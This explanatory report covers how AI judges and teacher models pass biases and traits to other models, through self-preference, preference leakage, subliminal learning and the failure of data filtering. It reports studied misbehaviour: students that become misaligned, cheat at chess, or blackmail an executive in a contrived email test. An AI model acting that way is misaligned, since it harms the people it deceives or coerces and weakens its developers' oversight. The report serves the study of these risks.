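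Researchers test for agreement with the user by putting an opinion in the prompt and comparing an answer that endorses it with one that doesn't. As described earlier, AI judges choose the sycophantic answer far more often than people do. Newer judges can also give too much weight to the request itself. Each *TASTE* proposal responds to a question about AI safety, and the instructions said not to focus on how well it answered that question. When both proposals responded to the same question, the question still seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test used only 18 pairs, so the gain is about three pairs.

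### When is self-preference an error?

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better, so counting how often it does so doesn't show bias. Suppose a model judges its own answers against a rival's on 200 questions. People prefer the model's answer on 120 and the rival's on 80. The model picks its own answer on 132, or 66% compared with people's 60%, which looks like a small bias.

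The judge's bias towards its own answers is larger when measured by its mistakes. On the 80 questions where the rival's answer was better, the judge wrongly picked its own 24 times, or 30%. On the other 120, it wrongly picked the rival's answer 12 times, or 10%. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this 20-point difference the error bias. It reports a bias of 17.8 points for GPT-4 on pairs in which one answer came from a related student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Having the judge reason in writing reduced the bias only to 15.6 points, while adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

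The measure assumes that the human labels are right and that the pairs in the two groups are about equally close, since even a fair judge makes more mistakes on close pairs. Questions with checkable answers avoid the need to trust human labels, but they are seldom about values.

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own outputs and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

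The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Self-preference would be especially harmful on tasks like these, where models still fall short of the human standard. If a developer let a model that favours its own output choose between its own drafts and an expert's, the student would learn from some of the preference labels to avoid what the expert did well.

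### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour answers written by a student of its own, or by a student of a related model. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. It occurs when a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. They describe three kinds of relatedness:

- Same model: one model both generates the data and judges the student.
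- Inheritance: the developer made one of the two by fine-tuning the other, or by training a model on the other's outputs.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes of, say, GPT, and share much of their design and pretraining data.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave the same 30,000 prompts to three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They used pretrained versions of the students because instruction-tuned versions might already have picked up habits from other teachers. The three teachers then judged the students' answers against each other on 500 hard questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0.

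Call a student's win rate a when its own teacher is the judge, and b when the judge is its opponent's teacher. The leakage score simplifies to the average, over the two students, of

(a − b) / (a + b).

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The score is zero if the two teachers agree about the students.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B students | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 14B students |
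|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how much two judges disagree, so two judges with identical biases would get zero. The scores near zero in the last row therefore don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the data generator and the judge, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

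| Relationship | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiment, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote answers, a fresh Mistral model learned from them, and the original teacher judged the new model. The teachers favoured these second-generation students almost as much as their direct students, so whatever they were responding to mostly survived a second round of copying. This is a single experiment on one base model, and it doesn't show what would happen over more generations.

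Leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels instead of answers, which fits the earlier point that copying exposes a student to more of a teacher's habits at once. Mixing in text written by people or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion, but no share of the teacher's data was clearly small enough to eliminate it. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, where several answers can be good.

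The judges did no better than guessing when asked whether they recognised their students, so asking them doesn't expose the problem. But a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Some of the traces were superficial, since leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and removing formatting had a similar effect. Because each test removed only one feature, the remaining leakage could come from other surface features or from more substantial preferences.

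Leakage hides inherited errors because the judge may reward the behavior the student learned by mistake. In the business-plan example, a student trained by the biased teacher flatters 55% of the time, and a student trained by an accurate judge flatters 27%. Suppose both students answer the same prompts, and identical answers count as half a win each. An accurate judge gives the more flattering student about 44% of the wins, but a judge with the teacher's bias gives it about 51%, so a developer who relied on the biased judge would keep the worse student.

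### Values that come from the base model

Reward models also inherit some biases from their base models, the existing language models that developers usually build them from. These biases are separate from any that come from the people or AI models that labelled the training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

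A reward model can score any text, so researchers can have it score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. Some of the same researchers did this in earlier work with the question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten reward models, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variance in token-rank differences.

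The new study used 54 questions, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, with word lists that psychologists had validated. For questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values.

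The difference is moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones. Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Of these five categories, only care clearly reversed on the questions about the worst thing, so the evidence for the others is weaker.

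To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that the base models gave to the agency and communion words. They found the same split in both the chat versions of Llama and Gemma and the pretrained versions, which had no instruction training.

They also calculated which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. By the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, this is log(q/p), up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. The difficulty is that a meaningless token can get a large value if it is merely a thousand times less improbable under Llama. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

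½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

A word whose probability rises from 10% to 50% scores about 0.48, while one whose probability rises from a trillionth to a billionth scores almost zero. On the original question, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

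Preference data reduces the inherited difference, but slowly. When the researchers trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on the same set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In these experiments, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to mitigate the difference, which is close to the number of human helpfulness comparisons behind constitutional AI. Even that much data didn't close the gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

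Single words are a limited test of what a reward model will favour in a full answer. But if two reward models trained on the same labels disagree, at least one must have an error that the labels alone can't explain. The comparison can't identify which one, and it would miss a bias that Llama and Gemma share.

### Judging research proposals

For *TASTE*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

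The lowest-scoring model matched the researchers about 41% of the time. Guessing would match them half the time, so a score well below that would suggest a consistent preference for proposals the researchers disliked. But with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The researchers often disagreed too. Before discussion, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments made with strong confidence. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, but in 23% they disagreed about what would work, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a small group's considered opinion, which is only a rough guide to which research would turn out best.

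The test may also underestimate both the researchers and Fable 5. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very few tokens and had no web search. More effort does seem to help Fable 5. Baig and colleagues found that it scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

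Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks and were scored on the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempt with less than half the computing power. The comparison with *TASTE* is loose, because designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills. But judgments about values are more like those in *TASTE*, since experiments can rarely settle them.

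### Can several judges cancel each other's errors?

Developers can ask several AI judges and average their scores. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose again that people prefer plain criticism of a business plan to flattery by 1 point. In one panel, each judge makes an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.34 points. In the other, every judge overvalues flattery by 1.2 points and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A single judge's root-mean-square error is about the same in both panels.

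| Number of judges | Chance of ranking the plain answer first, independent errors | Chance with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 37% |
| 9 | 99% | 16% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

Averaging removes the independent errors in both panels. This makes the second panel's verdict worse, because its judges rank the plain answer first only when an independent error happens to favor it.

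Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average over N judges has a standard deviation of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, this approaches σ√ρ, so even an unlimited panel is worth only 1/ρ independent judges.

In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with people roughly 90% of the time and with each other about as often, which gives a rough estimate of ρ. If two judges each matched people on 90% of pairs and made independent mistakes, they would agree with each other on only 82%. Agreement of 90% implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their mistakes, in which case even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because when a human label is wrong, two judges who are both right are counted as sharing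 a mistake.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may result in a panel that makes fewer but more similar mistakes.

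A mixed panel is more useful against preference leakage. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the two biases cancel out to an even split. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, such as one toward long or flattering answers. Judges from different companies may also favor the same student, because models from rival companies can be related through distillation. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

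## Can a teacher's traits pass through data that never mentions them?

A developer can search training data for length or flattery because both are visible in the text. But a student can also pick up a teacher's preference from text that has nothing to do with it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) demonstrated this with lists of numbers.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

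The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers take a language model and tell it that it loves owls. They do this in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might add 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
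4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the owl prompt. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student named owls much more often than the original model did. A control student, trained on numbers the model wrote without the owl prompt, did not show the same increase, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference. The result held for several other animals and for trees.

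Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or hostile answers. Its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. For the maths version, the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

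The researchers looked for the traits in the data by reading many examples and by asking language models to detect them, but neither method worked reliably. Changing the student gave better evidence that the signal doesn't lie in the data's meaning. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one built on Qwen2.5. Among the different models tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

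### Where the misaligned teacher came from

The misaligned teacher was the product of an unexpected effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. They reported in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code also began to endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical and financial advice.

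Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, studied how far misalignment spreads. They built 12 narrow sets of harmful examples by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task, so a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to become a bad finance tutor than a bad summariser of medical texts. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero.

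A narrow fault in a teacher's training can therefore become a general trait before any student is trained, so the reward error δ can extend beyond the prompts where the developer made the mistake.

### Why the same starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues consider a teacher and student that start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They prove that one small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

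Let θ0 be the shared starting weights and θ0 + εΔ the teacher's weights, where Δ is the direction in which the teacher moved and ε is how far. If the student takes a step s, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖s‖² − 2ε⟨s, Δ⟩.

For a very small step the first term is negligible, so the student moves closer whenever ⟨s, Δ⟩ is positive, which is the condition that *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses. To see why it can't be negative, let J describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJΔ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference is s = ηεJᵀJΔ, and therefore

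⟨s, Δ⟩ = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student sees.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this produces a preference for owls. Both weights start at 0. The model's tendency to write a certain number is a + b, and its preference for owls is 2a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, which raises its preference to 2 and, as a side effect, its tendency to write the number to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write the number. Since a and b affect that tendency equally, training raises both to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's tendency and has a preference for owls of 1, half the teacher's. If the preference were instead 2(a − b), the same training would leave the student's preference at 0.

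Real training breaks several of the theorem's assumptions:

- The theorem covers a single step, but training takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the later steps still point towards the teacher.
- The teacher has to stay close to the starting weights. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), moving the teacher further at first gives the student a clearer signal, but eventually makes the teacher's change harder to recover.
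- The guarantee has no force if the model handles the trait and the training data with entirely separate features, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes.
- In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights are the same as the original model's, and only its prompt is different. Δ is then zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the best-known result.

A shared starting point also turns out to be helpful but not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a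 median gain of 0.8 points. Number sequences can thus carry a trait between different models, but usually very weakly. (Ordinary prose can carry preferences between model families too, because faint traces of meaning survive in it.)

### How can a number change a preference?

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some words and numbers are entangled. A model can't set the probability of every token independently, so making "owl" more likely may also make "087" more likely. A student that learns to write "087" more often would then also say "owl" more often. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by removing the entangled numbers from the data, and the preference still passed to the student. Also, if training had simply made the word "cat" more likely, a student that prefers cats should sometimes name the cat as its least favourite animal, but it never does.

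Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they skipped those tokens in training, the student no longer picked up the teacher's preference. This shows where the signal is but doesn't explain why learning the numbers changes the student's preference.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. The owl prompt works much like such a vector, slightly shifting everything the teacher writes, including numbers. The student learns to reproduce the numbers by acquiring a similar vector, which also affects its answers about animals.

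The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Undoing the matching change in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. A steering vector could not make Qwen2.5 prefer four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those four from numbers either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, where students moved on average about a quarter of the way along the direction set by the teacher's prompt.

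A trait transfers this way only if both models share the same accidental links between numbers and animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights, then made both the teacher and the student from that model. The noise created more accidental links, and transfer became stronger.

A steering vector can't account for everything students learn this way. The original study tested only simple traits, a limitation that its authors acknowledge in a summary by Nature Asia. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder ones:

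| What the teacher had learned | Student's training data | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27% correct | 60% correct |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Numbers | not reported | 23.5% in French with a woman's name, 0% with a man's |
| Cheating in a chess game it can't win fairly | Numbers | cheats in 11% of games | cheats in 58% of games |

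The teacher counted letters correctly 95% of the time, so the student acquired about half of the improvement. The best steering vector the researchers could find raised accuracy only to 49%. Transfer also depended heavily on the setup. In another experiment, a student partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function from unrelated text, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose learned the answer format but nothing about the function.

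### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an economical method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each large table of weights, W0, as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W = W0 + (α/r) · BA.

B and A are two thin tables, r is their width (the rank), and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,500.

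Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. When the target animal was the cat, the original Qwen2.5 model named it in 9.5% of answers, while students named it in 11% at rank 2, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and the rank-8 students had trained with that prompt. Their 39% fell to 3% when the researchers tested them with no system prompt, and to 1% with a prompt that identified them as ChatGPT. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect.

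It is hard to say whether this conflicts with the original results on commercial models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues used that service to fine-tune GPT models and found strong and consistent transfer. If the service uses LoRA, the two sets of results are compatible, but if it adjusts all the weights, the effect can't be an artefact of LoRA.

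Later experiments on open models contradict the stronger claim. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, noticed that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at the middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student and students at every rank they tested acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

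The extra data has to be new. At the higher ranks, students that went through the same 10,000 lists 40 times still picked up less of the teacher's trait than students that saw 25,800 different lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the examples. When examples are plentiful or the student is less free to change, adopting the teacher's overall leaning becomes the simplest way to fit the data. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights also strengthened transfer, although a developer might reasonably expect them to prevent it.

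Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same system prompt they had used in training, so the dependence on context still stands.

### When the teacher only scores the student's words

In the experiments with numbers, the teacher generates all of the student's training data. Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment also passes to the student through on-policy distillation, where the teacher only rates text the student wrote. They compared this with training the student to copy the teacher's answers and with off-policy distillation, where the student learns to match the teacher's full probabilities on answers the teacher wrote.

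The teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained on harmful examples from one subject and task. They gave misaligned answers to 83% of test questions, compared with 7% for the original model. The students then trained on harmless prompts, either a broad mix of everyday requests or maths problems, and gave misaligned answers at these rates:

| Training method | Everyday requests | Maths problems |
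|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 58% | 26% |
| Off-policy distillation | 72% | 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 67% | 25% |

On everyday requests, the student in on-policy distillation became more misaligned than the one that copied answers, even though it never read any of the teacher's text. This may have happened because the student occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher rewarded it. To check this, the researchers trained another model and removed misaligned text before each update. This discarded 15–20% of the samples, but misalignment rose just as much.

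The everyday requests are a less pure test than lists of numbers because a misaligned teacher can give slightly worse advice that still passes the filter. This may explain part of the gap between the two columns. Another comparison avoids this problem by having students match the teacher's probabilities on correct solutions that the teacher hadn't written, which were supplied with the maths problems. These students still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

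The researchers also separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. They used two misaligned versions of Qwen3 14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. Each student learned to match the probabilities that one of these models, its teacher, assigned to text written by either model. Whichever model wrote the text, students of the medical model gave misaligned answers 52–53% of the time, compared with 13–16% for students of the sports model.

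On-policy distillation may also weaken the protection from using different base models. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the preference probably passed through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which influence the student even when no animal appears in the text. In one test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one once the researchers left those names out of the calculation.

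### Teachers with weakened safety training

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, varied the size of a fault in a teacher model and measured how much of it passed to the student. They used a steering vector to weaken the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained the student to copy those answers. The transfer ratio is the student's increase in unsafe answers, relative to a control student, divided by the teacher's increase.

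With Qwen2.5 7B, the most strongly steered teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4. Its student gave 60, compared with 6 for the control, so the student's increase was 54/88, or 0.61, of the teacher's. Milder steering led to less transfer, but only the weakest setting was safe. With Llama-2 7B, by contrast, a teacher that gave 45 unsafe answers produced a student that gave only 5. Substantial transfer began only when the teacher gave 94, and its student then gave 25.

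Each figure is based on 100 requests and a single AI judge. Konig and colleagues also didn't test random steering vectors, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any way. Still, the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that a moderately faulty teacher is harmless.

### How much does this matter in ordinary training?

The subliminal channel matters most when the data shows no visible signs of a trait, either because the developer deleted them or because the teacher's data is about another subject. For example, a developer might use a flattering model only to write code and assume that its flattery doesn't matter.

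The conditions for strong transfer are common. Teacher and student often share a base model, as in constitutional AI, and the datasets are large enough. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, learned from more than four times as many examples as the fully fine-tuned student that acquired a love of cats. But Olmo 3's main teachers had different base models from its own, which should have made this kind of transfer much weaker.

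Most of the experiments probably overstate the danger in other ways. The researchers gave their teachers exaggerated traits and usually trained each student on only one teacher's output. Commercial models learn from many sources, and their teachers' errors are usually milder. Teachers can also pass on good behaviour this way. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students on everyday requests, all three methods brought misalignment back close to its original level.

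The dependence on the system prompt is harder to interpret. A trait that appears only under the prompt used in training will affect fewer conversations, but a developer who tests the student under a different prompt may miss it.

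## Why do unwanted traits survive when the training data is filtered?

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, so a developer can mostly avoid it by choosing a teacher from another model family. Even then, filtering often fails to remove unwanted traits. In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal research update on why deleting bad examples from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data works so poorly. The Olmo 3 team had removed much of their models' verbosity by filtering, but the DeepMind team found that some traits remained after they deleted the examples that mattered most.

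Google DeepMind's earlier update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team don't extend that finding to other companies' models, and they warn that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. But if a model gets unwanted traits from SFT, the obvious first remedy is to delete the examples that show them.

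### Swapping the teacher

The June update follows three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and Olmo 3 doesn't:

- Negative emotion. The researchers tell the model again and again that its answer is wrong, and an AI grader scores the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the grader counts how often it doubts, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really is 2026. The test has 800 prompts.
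- Blackmail. In a highly contrived scenario adapted from an Anthropic safety test, a model with access to a company's email could use an executive's affair as leverage. The grader counts how often it does.

To find out where these traits came from, the team took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, before any SFT, and trained it on 10,000 prompts chosen at random from Olmo 3's SFT data. They used the same prompts each time and changed only the source of the answers. One set had Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others had new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 or Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

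The student showed both blackmail and date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when it learned from Olmo's original answers. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores also rose and fell with their teachers'. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the answers. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

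Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because the Gemini model was still clearly more negative than Olmo after training on Olmo's data.

Olmo 3 is a weak comparison for blackmail because it hardly ever noticed the opportunity. The Gemini students are a better comparison because those trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others. When they did notice it, they were the least likely to use blackmail.

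### Deleting an answer or replacing it

The team then looked for the answers responsible. They tested several groups of prompts they suspected, such as the 734 where either teacher's answer mentioned a date and the 540 where either teacher role-played. For each group, they trained one student on Gemini's answers inside the group and Olmo's answers outside it, and another on the reverse. They also trained students on data with the group removed.

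The date prompts, only about 7% of the data, determined whether the student became confused about dates, and the role-play prompts, about 5%, determined whether it blackmailed. But when the team deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, both traits remained almost unchanged.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the student treats its training answers as evidence about which of two characters it should play, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't. Suppose also that the answers that mention dates shift the log-odds by 6 towards the character of the teacher that wrote them, and that all the other answers together shift the log-odds by 3 in the same way. The weights are invented, and the last column gives the actual result.

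| Answers that mention dates | All other answers | Log-odds | Chance of the doubting character | Date confusion in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 6 + 3 = 9 | 99.99% | Present |
| Deleted | Gemini | 3 | 95% | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | −6 + 3 = −3 | 5% | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | 6 − 3 = 3 | 95% | Present |
| Olmo | Olmo | −6 − 3 = −9 | 0.01% | Absent |

Deleting the date answers removes the strongest evidence for the doubting character but adds no evidence against it, so the weaker evidence in the remaining answers is enough for the model to learn it. Replacing the date answers adds strong evidence against that character.

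The arithmetic fits less well when Gemini answers a random share of all the prompts. It predicts a sudden switch, with a 14% chance of the doubting character when Gemini's share is 40% and an 86% chance when it is 60%, but in the experiment date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The student therefore probably wasn't choosing between two complete characters, although something seems to accumulate as Gemini's share grows. Blackmail emerged with fewer of Gemini's answers, and its results were noisier.

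Blackmail was also harder to trace to one source. No other group of prompts affected date confusion by more than its size would suggest, but almost every group affected blackmail. One group contained 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, each of which at least one teacher had refused to answer. The student blackmailed more often even when the only Gemini answers in its training data were to those 89 prompts.

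The team think that Gemini blackmails largely because it readily plays roles, and that a student which learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. A developer trying to remove blackmail would have had little reason to look for role-play. Side effects of this kind are hard to predict in general. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes a contest to predict the results of an experiment. A research group had trained a model to show more or less of each of 24 traits, then measured the effect on all 24. The winning predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, on a scale where 0 means no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score. The figure falls to 0.28 if the winner's blank entries count as predictions of no effect.

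### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind began with seven possible reasons why filtering fails, and the experiments with swapped teachers weaken several of them.

| Explanation | Why filtering would fail | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mild traces | Faint examples of the trait get past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | A teacher with the same starting weights passes on traits through unrelated data | Unlikely, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights |
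| A persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves like the Gemini it read about in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| A persona from post-training | The student infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible |
| Underspecified behaviour | The prompts don't settle how to act in the test, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, possible for negative emotion |
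| Bad prompts | Certain prompts produce the trait whoever answers them | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion |
| A trait fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the same result | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion |

Both persona explanations come from the persona selection model, which holds that a model in training in effect infers what sort of assistant would have produced its training data. On this view, a student trained on thousands of one teacher's answers would adopt a whole character, including traits that none of those answers show.

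The main possible explanations for why blackmail and date confusion survive filtering are therefore mild traces of the trait in the remaining data and a persona the model infers from the answers. The team say they can't tell which is responsible. Their experiments show which group of prompts matters, but not what in the other answers preserves the trait when that group is missing.

### The same experiment on open models

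Few people outside Google can train Gemini, but a later study replicated the experiment with open models. In each test, a teacher answered 20,000 prompts similar to those in Olmo 3's SFT data, and a student from a different model family trained on the answers with LoRA. AI graders again scored the results.

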